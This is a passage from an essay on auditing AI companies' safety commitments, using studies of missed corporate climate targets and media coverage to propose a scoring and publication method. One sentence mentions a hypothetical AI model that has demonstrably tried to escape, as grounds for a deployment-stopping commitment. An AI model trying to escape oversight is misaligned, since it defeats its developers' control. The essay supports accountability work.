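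The media covered only three of the 88 failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three firms had admitted failing. Only 26 of the 78 sustainability reports that the researchers found from failed firms did so. News stories about FedEx and Kraft Heinz mentioned the failure in the headline. Over roughly the next two weeks, both firms' shares did 4% to 6% worse than expected, though two cases are too few to show that the stories caused this.

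Newspapers report broken election promises more than kept ones, but the press covered 8% of the climate targets that companies met and 3% of those they missed. This is probably because reporters depended on the firms for information. All 12 firms that issued a press release about their result had met their targets, and all 12 got coverage. Much of what AI companies promise is similarly hard for reporters to check, so a catalogue built from news and admissions could mostly count against companies that are open about their mistakes. Evaluators can counter this by recording who revealed each failure and by searching just as hard for failures at companies that admit none.

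More pressure doesn't always help, either. Targets disappeared more often in countries where firms had to disclose environmental information. The researchers suggest that these firms may have been under more pressure to succeed and found it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. But targets disappeared less often among firms whose emissions got more media coverage. Pressure probably works best when someone also notices when targets are dropped.

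A table with a row for each important safety measure and a column for each company could give companies credit for making promises. Each cell would show whether the company has made no promise, has promised the measure, or has carried it out. A company that promised and failed would then look no worse than one that promised nothing. Some rows could come from AI Lab Watch's list of good commitments that no company had made at the time of writing, such as to stop deploying a model once it has demonstrably tried to escape. But the evaluator has to decide which measures belong in the table, while the grades depend only on what companies chose to promise, so the table and the grades should be kept separate.

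Stein-Perlman also considers most safety policies so weak and vague that a company could comply with them and still be unsafe, so he thinks tracking compliance gets too much attention compared with tracking safety itself. That is a good reason to present compliance results alongside an assessment of safety practice, such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral and moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth. The two results should stay separate so that good safety practices can't hide broken promises.

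### What to publish

Evaluators should publish the full count by label, a range for the share kept, and the data for every commitment. For Company A, the short version could read:

> Company A made 40 commitments and withdrew none. It kept 14, partly kept four and did not keep three. Five cannot be verified, eight were not triggered and six are not yet due. Of the 26 that applied, it kept between 54% and 73% in full.

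Most people will read only the last sentence, so it has to be fair on its own. A range like "between 54% and 73%" is less catchy than a letter grade, but a journalist can quote it without misleading readers.

The data for each commitment should include its wording, date and source, any conditions, the evidence, each coder's grade, and whether the company promised something new or only to continue an existing practice. Readers who disagree with a choice can then recalculate the result. Wang and colleagues expected the information they released to allow this, and Mellon, Prosser and colleagues (2021) published the data behind their study of the Conservative manifesto. Someone who thinks promises about severe risks should count triple could apply that weight in a few minutes, which would put A ahead of B, and other readers could see how the ranking changed.

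The timing should be predictable too. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms announce their climate target results on set dates, as they do with earnings, so that the media and investors pay attention at the same time. An evaluator of AI companies could publish on the same day each year and ask every company for its evidence a month or two earlier. Each edition should list the previous edition's commitments and explain what happened to any that are missing.
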